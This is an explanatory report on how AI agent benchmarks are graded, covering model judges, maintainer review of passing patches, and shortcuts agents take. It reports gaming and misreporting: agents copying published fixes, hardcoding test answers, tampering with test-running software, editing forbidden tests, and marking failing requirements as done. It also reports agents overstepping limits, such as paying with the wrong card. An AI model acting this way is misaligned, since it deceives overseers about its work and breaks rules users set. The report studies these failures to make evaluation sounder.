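| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

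The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed attempt, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Replacing the older judges' models with GPT-5.2 also made them stricter, but their overall agreement stayed well below the verifier's. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from the model, though their other experiments suggest that the model also matters. When the verifier used GPT-4o for every step, it wrongly passed 36% of failed attempts on the first set.

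The figures probably make the verifier look more accurate than it is. Its developers used the set of 140 attempts to test successive versions, so it should do well there. For the other set, the Browserbase annotators first judged each attempt on their own, then could change their labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The comparison uses their final labels.

The verifier's kappa with the annotators' first, independent labels was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the attempts they considered successful. The annotators' kappa with each other at that stage was 0.57. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on showing the annotators the verifier's answers.

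Some of the changed labels were corrections. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator first accepted its answer because it had set the right filters, then saw from the verifier's explanation that a cheaper car was visible in the results. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation that is wrong, and 31 of the 34 changes to outcome labels were from success to failure. The annotators did not see explanations from the other two judges, so only the verifier's explanations could have swayed them.

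The choice of judge can make a great difference to a benchmark's results. Rosset and colleagues regraded attempts by Fara-7B and by an agent using GPT-5:

| Suite and agent | Score from the suite's own judge | Score from the Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |

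On WebVoyager, the gap between the agents grows from 16 points to 33. A lenient judge wrongly passes more of the weaker agent's attempts because more of them are failures.

The verifier also rejects good work, so the lower scores are not necessarily accurate. Its measured error rates cannot be used to correct them, because correcting GPT-5's 71.0% with either pair of rates from CUAVerifierBench gives a true success rate above 100%. The rates were measured on attempts by Fara-7B and evidently do not hold for a much stronger agent.

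### When evaluators follow different rules

Two careful judges can still disagree if the task does not make clear what counts as success. For Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, this was one of several reasons why published WebVoyager scores are hard to compare. They reviewed all 643 tasks and found four kinds of ambiguity:

- Most tasks imply which website to use but do not require it, so an agent that gets stuck can turn to a search engine.
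- Some instructions do not mean what they say. A task to "book" a hotel near the Louvre only requires the agent to find one.
- More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have passed. Evaluators replace them with new ones, but a date many months ahead can take more clicks in a calendar.
- Some answers depend on when and where the agent runs, such as which locksmiths are open now.

Developers also ran the tests differently. Some counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, while others did not say how they handled one. The makers of Browser Use left out 55 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues consider many of them only difficult. Another company, Skyvern, changed a task that asked for a five-star recipe to accept any recipe with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

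The Browser Use team also had people review attempts that its automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, but not those it had marked as passed, so the review could only raise the score. The audit by Gan and colleagues could also only raise scores, although they report the original scores alongside the corrected ones.

Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark with fixed rules. Each task names its website, and a script sets the dates a certain number of days ahead. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the agent may retry after an outage but not after its own mistake. Two people grade each attempt using written criteria for that task. They agreed 95.9% of the time. The Browserbase annotators, judging independently, agreed 79.6% of the time, but the two groups graded different tasks and agents.

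Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in early 2025, completed 68.6% of the tasks under these rules, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website.

The stricter rules do not explain the whole difference. Akkil and colleagues also removed tasks that a model could answer from memory or with a simple search, added harder ones, and reduced the total to 535. OpenAI had left out an unknown number of tasks. The two percentages therefore come from different sets of tasks, and comparing them cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the tasks. Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which has its own web agent and may benefit from a competitor's lower score.

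### Choosing between scripts and judges

On TIMEWARP, the benchmark with websites from different eras, Ishmam and Marino graded the same attempts with scripts and with GPT-5.1, and the verdicts matched 99.87% of the time. In a separate check of 200 attempts, the model judge agreed with a person on 98.5%.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the graders detect failures. GPT-5.1 passed 757 of the 768 attempts in the first comparison, so a program that passed everything would have matched it 98.57% of the time. The attempts were also unusual because Ishmam and Marino wanted successful examples for training, so they gave the agent the desired answer and a plan that people had edited. Its replies were probably closer to the expected wording than an agent's would be in an ordinary test.

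The judge also had a much easier task than in WebVoyager. It only had to compare a short reply with a reference answer, rather than work out from dozens of screenshots what the agent had done. Even so, it once rejected a correct list of order codes because they were in a different sequence from the reference.

Good scripts take effort to write. For each goal in TIMEWARP, the script had to accept the reference answer and three other correct replies, and reject three near misses and the answers to other goals. A second reviewer, usually a model, then tried to fool the script. This process exposed five wrong reference answers. It produced scripts for all but two of the 231 goals, which only a judge could grade.

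| | Scripted check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for each new task, almost nothing for each attempt | Low for each new task, from one model call to more than 60 for each attempt |
| Repeatability | The same record always gets the same verdict | The verdict can change from one call to the next |
| Typical false negative | A correct answer in an unexpected form | A minor flaw that the judge treats as a failure |
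| Typical false positive | A mistake that the script does not look for | A false claim or a missed requirement that the judge overlooks |

The Universal Verifier makes more than 60 calls on a typical attempt with 47 screenshots. When Rosset and colleagues ran it repeatedly with the same instructions, its agreement with human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.71.

A script is usually the better choice when the evaluator controls the website and the answer has only a few valid forms. It is also better for comparing agents tested months apart, because the grader stays the same. Designers can sometimes adapt a task so that a script can grade it. For example, when an agent buys something in TIMEWARP's shop, the site displays a code that depends on the product and chosen options. The agent has to report this code, so a simple text comparison shows whether it bought the right thing.

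Model judges suit open-ended tasks and live websites better than checkers do. The choice of judge depends on which error matters more. The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed attempt but rejects about a third of successful ones, so it would suit a buyer better than it would suit a safety team.

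## Is work that passes the grader good enough to use?

A verdict can be correct under a benchmark's rule even when nobody would accept the work. Suppose an agent fixes the export bug by copying the whole export function and correcting the comparison in the copy. The tests rightly pass, because the file now contains all 100 rows. But the project now has two versions of the function to maintain, so a maintainer would probably send the change back. Better tests would not help, because tests check what the program does and the maintainer objects to how the code is written.

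### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of those patches had passed the hidden tests. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them who or what had written it.

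Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the projects had all merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The adjusted gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, although pytest had only one reviewer, who may have been strict.

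The maintainers chose between three main reasons for a rejection:

- The patch does not resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- It breaks other code.
- The code is poor, for example because it is verbose or ignores the project's standards.

The first two are mostly grading errors, since the tests passed code that does not work. Only in the third is the grade correct, though the maintainer still does not want the work. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

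Two of METR's assumptions could make the agents look worse than they are. First, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, although audits have found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject valid solutions. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches on 27 tasks and found valid ones on one task (3.7%). Correcting for that rate made little difference. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and even in a random sample of 27 tasks, finding one with valid patches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Some of the 24-point gap could therefore come from faulty tests. The finding about patches that passed does not depend on this assumption.

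Second, the agents had no chance to respond to the review. Human programmers usually revise a pull request after comments, and the gold patches were the versions the projects finally merged. Dividing by 0.68 corrects for inconsistent maintainers but not for this advantage. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the problems, and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

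A request for changes can be minor, so METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to a merge. The scores were still only about half as high as the test scores, even though METR helped the agents by removing stray debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better. METR found weak signs that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, by 9.6 points a year. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

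Records of everyday use also show that people discard a lot of what agents write. SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of about 18,000 coding sessions from 707 public repositories. Only 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in commits, the saved versions of a project. In 45.7% of the analysed turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Some of the discarded code may have been fine, since users also change their minds about what they want.

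### Adding quality to the success criterion

Senior SWE-Bench reports two success rates. For the "basic" rate, a patch must pass both the tests written in advance and tests that a second agent writes to fit the submitted solution. For the "tasteful" rate, the patch must also score above 0.5 on a list of criteria for the task, stay below 2× on a measure of bloat, and score more than 2 out of 5 both for following the codebase's practices and for quality relative to an expert's solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both judge the last two conditions, and the benchmark averages their scores. Snorkel AI deliberately set the thresholds low and calibrated them against human reviewers.

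These are some of the results from late November 2026:

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of basic solves that are also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |

Gemini 4 Argon solves many more tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the basic measure but fewer on the tasteful one, so a team that has to maintain the code might reasonably prefer the older model. But the two judges come from Anthropic and OpenAI, as do the nine models with the highest tasteful rates. Those models may write better code, or the judges may score code higher when it resembles their own.

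### Most of the tests, few of the assignments

A well-written change can also be of little use because part of it is missing. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents on 101 large assignments, each in a different repository. The agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, receives a brief handoff, and has to find the requirements in conversations and workplace records before building anything. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the agent has eight hours and that the average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

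| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

A hypothetical assignment shows how both columns can be right. Suppose it has eight requirements with five tests each. The agent builds five requirements correctly, never learns about two, and misunderstands the last. It passes 25 of the 40 tests (62.5%), but the assignment is incomplete. Now suppose the agent receives all eight requirements in writing at the start. It correctly builds one of the two requirements it missed before, passes two of the other's tests, and still misunderstands the last. It now passes 32 tests (80%), but the assignment is still incomplete.

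Xuan's experiment produced much the same result. When GPT-6 Astra was given the complete requirements upfront, it passed about 79% of the tests but did not complete more assignments.

The agents must be getting some assignments entirely right and missing whole pieces of others. If every test instead had an independent 63% chance of passing, an agent would complete 8% of the assignments only if each had five or six tests. With 40 tests each, it would complete almost none.

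Claude Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases when a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Mistakes with requirements it knew about accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement.

It then reported 826 requirements as done, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. These errors may matter more to a user than the low completion rate. An incomplete change can save the user a lot of work if it comes with an accurate list of what is missing, but if nearly a third of the "done" items are wrong, the user has to check them all.

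The all-or-nothing rule also means that a single unfair test makes an assignment impossible to complete. This could be another reason why the completion rate did not rise when agents received the full requirements. The results may also depend on the simulated colleagues, who are all played by one language model. Real colleagues might volunteer more or less information.

Other suites, including ExpertCrowd-SWE, which gives partial credit, show a similar gap between partial and complete success. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of payment integrations from the company Stripe, agents scored 78.1% on average but passed every required check in only 29.4% of runs. The average is more useful to a programmer who will finish the work, while the share of complete runs matters more to someone who wants the agent to work unsupervised.

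### Requests that no test covers

Users also ask for things that these benchmarks do not include. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent for everyday work in programming tools made by JetBrains, the researchers' employer. A language model sorted the roughly 14,000 user messages into 16 types. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%, but together they make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In the other messages, users asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review something or run a command. The labels are approximate, since three classifier models agreed with each other on only about 76% of them.

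About half of the sessions had a single message, but a third had three or more, and in these longer sessions users often switched between types of request. The first message averaged 31 words and later ones 16 to 19. Other groups of users behave differently. The requests that Kim and colleagues drew from SWE-chat averaged 1,427 characters, several times as long. In the three public collections that Slinko and colleagues examined, the mix of requests also differed from the JetBrains data and from one collection to the next. They conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that designers should name the users they have in mind and measure what those users do.

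Their method, SWE-TaskFlow, adapts an existing benchmark to such a target. It keeps the repository, the requested change and the tests, but splits the instruction into three messages and adds questions about the code. To measure how closely the result matches real sessions, they compare three distributions: the length of sessions (L), the types of request (T) and the transitions from one type to the next (R). Each similarity S is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The overall score is

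alignment = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3).

Splitting the messages gives similarities of 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582, for a score of 59.6. Adding the questions raises the score to 77.8. The original SWE-bench Pro instructions score zero, partly because the target includes only sessions with at least three messages, which a single-message task can never match.

In a pilot on 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks, four models attempted each task with the full instruction and with the instruction split into three messages. Splitting roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they vary between runs, so the pilot gives no clear sign that split tasks are harder. But the three messages still contain every original requirement, including those that SWE-bench Pro's designers added to suit the tests. The pilot therefore tests whether an agent can handle a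 detailed specification that arrives in parts, and real users may never write a specification that detailed.

A model judge grades replies to the added questions against reference answers. The four models answered 70% to 83% correctly. Slinko and colleagues have no comparable way to grade a plan or a code review, so the benchmark still excludes those requests.

### Reaching the goal and causing harm

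A web agent can do what the user asked and still cause damage in the process. When Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which includes a customer-service suite about airline bookings, they found agents that had booked a flight with the wrong credit card. Agents with equal scores can also pose very different risks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details while attempting the task.

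A harmful attempt can pass if the check doesn't cover the harm. Suppose the customer who wants the kettle has saved both a personal card and an employer's card, and the agent pays with the employer's. The script checks only the product, quantity and address, so the attempt passes.

A broader check could compare the whole database before and after the attempt. It would catch the wrong card and any other unwanted change to the records, though it would need a list of harmless changes to ignore, such as an updated search history. It would also miss harm that doesn't change the shop's records, such as the agent typing the card number into a form on another site. A grader has to examine the trajectory to catch that kind of harm, as the Universal Verifier does when it looks for side effects.

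Another option is to list forbidden actions in advance. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 workdays in which an agent handles routine duties and a larger project using nine business systems. A workday counts as solved only if the agent completes every duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved less than 20%. An agent can fail a workday by leaving a duty unfinished or by doing something prohibited, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that it is dangerous. The list of prohibited actions also covers only the harms that the designers thought of.

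Coding agents can ignore prohibitions too. Cornelißen reports that 94 assignments in SWE-CoWork explicitly forbade changes to existing tests, but agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them.

### The case for narrow criteria

METR's baseline also gives a reason not to use human acceptance as a benchmark's success criterion. The maintainers asked for changes to about a third of the gold patches, which their own projects had merged. If hidden tests rejected a third of the reference solutions, designers would throw those tasks out. Maintainers' standards may also shift as agents write more of the code in open-source projects, so a merge rate measured in 2026 might mean something different a few years later. A fixed set of tests has known gaps, but it applies the same rule to every agent and is easy to rerun. METR suggests treating benchmark scores as one piece of evidence about usefulness,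 and does not suggest that people stop using them to compare models.

For a rough ranking, the narrow rule often works well enough. The four models with the highest basic rates on Senior SWE-Bench are all among the six with the highest tasteful rates. The quality scores may also penalize good alternative solutions, much as overly strict tests do, because the judges compare each patch with one expert's solution.

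A benchmark can sometimes test quality without asking anyone's opinion. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) presents 69 tasks that each consist of 5 to 15 requests on the same codebase, and the agent starts each step from the code it wrote in the previous ones. An agent that copies an export function in the first step may have to fix or extend both copies later, and if it forgets one, a test can fail. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the tasks, and 38 tasks were not solved by any of them. However, ordinary bugs carry forward in the same way as poor design, so the score alone cannot show which of the two caused a failure.

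## Can an agent score without doing the task?

An agent can also pass a check without working out a solution. With the export bug, the model may reproduce the project's own fix from its training data, the agent may find that fix during the attempt, or it may add a special case for exactly 100 rows. Many researchers call looking up the fix or adding a special case "reward hacking", because training rewards a model for passing the check, however it does so.

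### Solutions in the training data

Developers train models on the same open-source projects that supply the tasks in SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could recite SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the ID, description, gold patch and tests of each task, and let it question the models for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach. After each turn, a model judge rated how much new detail about the task the reply contained. In cases of strong contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

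All three models reproduced the gold patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini repeated the new rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers of the change. Claude quoted word for word a comment from another project's code. GPT-5.2-Chat, prompted with part of an issue's title, recalled the two-line repair for django-11451, the login task. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the two lines before the step that looks for an email address, which breaks every login by email.

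OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, and reciting a patch on request does not show that a model needs it to solve the task. There is stronger evidence from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 and that the repository probably dated from just before then. The parameter appears in Django's release notes, so the model could have learned about it without seeing the benchmark.

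Knowing the solution helps most on badly specified tasks like this one. If a description contains everything the tests check, a capable model can work out the repair, and remembering it adds little. But a model can't reliably deduce an arbitrary name that appears only in the tests. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and 20 that depend on an unstated detail. A model that has never seen the solutions solves 90% of the sound tasks and 10% of the others, scoring 74%. If exposure to the solutions raises these rates to 95% and 70%, the score rises to 90%, and 12 of the 16 extra points come from the 20 badly specified tasks.

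OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much models had been exposed to the benchmark in training. It found fewer and milder cases of such contamination on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word.

### Looking up the fix

When designers restore a repository to its state before a fix, the fix stays in the repository's history unless they also delete the later versions. Adams, Patankar and Martin describe this problem at their company, Poolside, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The model had learned to find the fix in the history. After Poolside removed the later versions, agents looked for the fix on GitHub and then elsewhere on the web.

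Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, measured how common such lookups are. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an auditing agent, without knowing which attempts had passed, read 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

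Cursor then removed the history and blocked network access except to package registries, the sites programmers install libraries from. It reran the agents on SWE-bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages.

| Benchmark and model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro, Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
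| Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the open environment but lower than both in the sealed one.

Opus apparently didn't need all the fixes it retrieved. If the 63% comes from the attempts behind the 87.1% score, Opus passed about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix. Its score fell only 14 points without access to the fixes, which suggests it could solve about three quarters of those tasks on its own. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another frontier model, which copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

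Datacurve found the same behavior in the sample it used to check SWE-bench Pro's verdicts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 each took the fix from the history in more than 12% of the attempts reviewed, while most other models ignored it. Clawdbytes (2026) reports that these attempts made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. That seems to conflict with Cursor's results, in which Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro in the sealed environment. Opus 4.6 may have been able to solve most of those tasks without the history, or the prompts may have affected the results, since Jain saw more lookups when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. Datacurve's sample was also small, with only 90 attempts per model configuration.

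Lookups became much more common in 2026 and then dropped sharply. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. It counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent deliberately chose to use a concrete shortcut that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

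The two developers may have trained the habit out of their models, but the newest models may also have had less to find, because Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the history and the network. A model that commits fewer violations can also get a lower score. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested other models on 20 tasks chosen for their difficulty, in a container with no network access and no later versions of the code. Nearly all the models still searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Training may encourage this. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model trained in containers that still held the fixes tended to look for them in the version history.

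### Looking up the answer on the web

Web agents can find a benchmark's answers online. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which an agent working on AssistantBench located the reference answer in a research paper or in the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They also saw agents raise their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of searching. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about software projects, gave agents a GitHub login that also opened the benchmark's own repository. A few agents went straight there and read the reference answers.

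BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require extensive searching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes two corrections to the model's BrowseComp scores, made a month after release with a better method of detecting leaked answers. In the best single-agent run, the new method flagged three more cases, which Anthropic marked as wrong, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run with several cooperating agents, it flagged 11 cases. Anthropic blocked the pages with the leaks and reran the questions, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points.

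Blocking the web altogether would turn BrowseComp into a test of memory. Evaluators can block pages known to contain the answers, as Anthropic does, but they have to find every copy first. Deciding which pages should be off limits is also harder than in a coding task. An agent that has to name a highly rated film on Netflix is supposed to look for a page with the answer, and a research paper that quotes the question and its answer can appear in the search results alongside legitimate sources.

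Test suites such as WebArena, which use copies of websites, can block the agent's access to everything else. On the live web, looking things up is part of the skill being tested, so Dong and colleagues recommend dating both tasks and answers.

### Whether a lookup is cheating

A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug would normally use it, and most employers would approve. An agent that does the same breaks no stated rule unless its instructions forbid it. Sometimes the environment contains evidence that a fix exists. In one of Jain's examples, the agent had to repair the program jq, but the container also had a newer copy installed without the bug. The agent inferred that someone had fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

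Researchers differ on what counts as cheating. Gui considers it honest to read the history as a routine step, even if that reveals a later version, or to use a solution the model remembers from training. Gui counts a deliberate search for later versions as reward hacking. Adams and colleagues describe a harder case from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent that had to write an image-rendering program found a similar one on its author's website and used it as inspiration. They do not call this cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill.

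An explicit rule against looking up solutions makes it fair to penalise an agent that breaks it. Adams and colleagues added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from other versions of the project. Their model, which was particularly prone to lookups, made fewer of them but did not stop.

Looking up existing fixes changes what the score measures, whether or not the agent is to blame. With open access, a benchmark of old bugs tests whether an agent can either fix a bug or find someone else's fix. Such a score may reflect some work on open-source software, but it is little guide to performance on a company's private code, where there is no published fix to find. Jain accepts open access when the evaluator wants to test how agents use the surrounding material and the published results make the conditions clear.

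Obtaining the hidden tests is harder to defend, because ordinary work has no equivalent. One agent in Cursor's audit found a public copy of the benchmark that included the tests and the gold patch. Another obtained the test files and wrote the expected error message into its code.

### Satisfying the check but not the request

An agent can exploit tests without seeing them. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests of two scientific benchmarks. In a Terminal-Bench task that Luo and colleagues examined, the agent was told the first six characters of the correct answer. It made up a constant for its calculation, and the output began with those characters and passed.

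Wrong solutions can pass the tests for many tasks, even in carefully repaired benchmarks. For SWE-bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults in the original tasks. Yet *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports wrong patches that pass the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security setting that rejected only the two inputs used in the tests. The 23% figure is the share of tasks that an agent could exploit, which can be much higher than the share it does exploit. The same audit confirmed exploits in only four of 142 passing attempts from eight entries to Terminal-Bench 2.

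An agent can also interfere with the grading. The original SWE-bench Pro harness ran the hidden tests in the container that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks by tampering with the software that runs the tests, without changing any of the project's code. They now copy only the agent's patch into a fresh container and grade it there. Lin's grader for Multi-step SWE rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected results, and a step scores zero if the tests fail to run. The benchmark's designers also attacked their own graders during development to look for gaps.

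### Sealing the environment

Deleting later versions from a repository is easy, and SWE-bench's maintainers have now done so. But in Cursor's audit, agents found far more of the fixes on the web than in the repository's history. When Poolside blocked GitHub, it found that its own setup and grading software needed the site to install libraries. Agents also tried web archives, other code hosts and package registries. Cursor's sealed environment still allowed package registries, so agents might have been able to download a later release of the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version of the benchmark that hides the history and blocks GitHub, and warns that these measures may not be complete.

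To repair one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues closed off its history, and repeating the original lookup no longer worked. But one in seven new attempts found a copy of a hidden test elsewhere in the container. They recommend testing every repair with fresh attempts, which also show whether an agent can still solve the task honestly.

Dan and colleagues use the strictest rule, which lets the container connect only to the model. This stopped the lookups, but when agents could not download a library they needed, some built a fake one outside the patch. These attempts would have passed in the agent's own container, but they failed in the clean one.

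A closed network also rules out some tasks and makes others less realistic. In Multi-step SWE, only 56 of the 69 tasks run without public network access. Programmers normally read documentation online and use a project's history to understand why the code looks as it does. Cursor deleted the entire history, which is simpler than deleting only the later versions but also removes the part that helps explain the code.

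An agent in a sealed environment can still use a fix it memorized in training. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks without network access, but the public fixes are older than the model, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot stop it from remembering them.

### New, private and dated tasks

Newly written tasks, such as those in DeepSWE, protect against agents remembering solutions from training or looking them up. But they cost far more to produce than tasks collected automatically from GitHub, and the protection weakens once the tasks and successful attempts are public, because later models can train on them.

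Keeping tasks private delays this. SWE-bench Pro has two private sets, and SlackBench provides its full set of reference answers only to researchers who ask. But outsiders cannot check private tasks for faults. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro covered only the public tasks, so nobody outside knows whether the private ones have as many faults. Testing a commercial model over the internet also makes the tasks less private, because the instructions and code pass through the model developer's servers.

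Other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, keep collecting recent issues. An evaluator who knows when a model's training data ends can then use only later tasks. This prevents memorisation, but an agent can still look up the answer, because a task built from a merged pull request has a public fix from its first day. The tasks also change from month to month, so a lower score may only mean that the latest batch is harder.

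The easiest defence is a marker, often called a canary string. Designers put a unique sequence of characters in every file of a benchmark, and developers exclude any document that contains it from their training data. OpenAI recommends that developers apply such filters strictly and that designers protect their files with passwords. Both measures depend on other people's cooperation, and neither covers the original sources. GPT-5.2's information about `edit_only` came from Django's release notes, where benchmark designers could not have put a marker.

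### Reading the trajectories

An agent that looks up the solution usually leaves traces in the record of its attempt, even when the final patch looks legitimate. For *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside found that all four of its agent benchmarks allowed such lookups to some degree. It removed the leaked histories, ran a model judge over every attempt by its two models, and checked the results by hand, finding no significant reward hacking.

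The judge can miss things. Adams and colleagues note that theirs detects only the kinds of shortcut they already know about, so people also have to read samples. Anthropic's second method found cases that its first had missed. Human reviewers can also disagree with each other. Two researchers on Luo's team labelled 39 passing attempts as earned or unearned and agreed on 87%, but kappa was only 0.25 because most attempts received the same label. A trajectory also rarely shows that a model remembered a solution, unless this appears in the model's reasoning, as it did with GPT-5.2.

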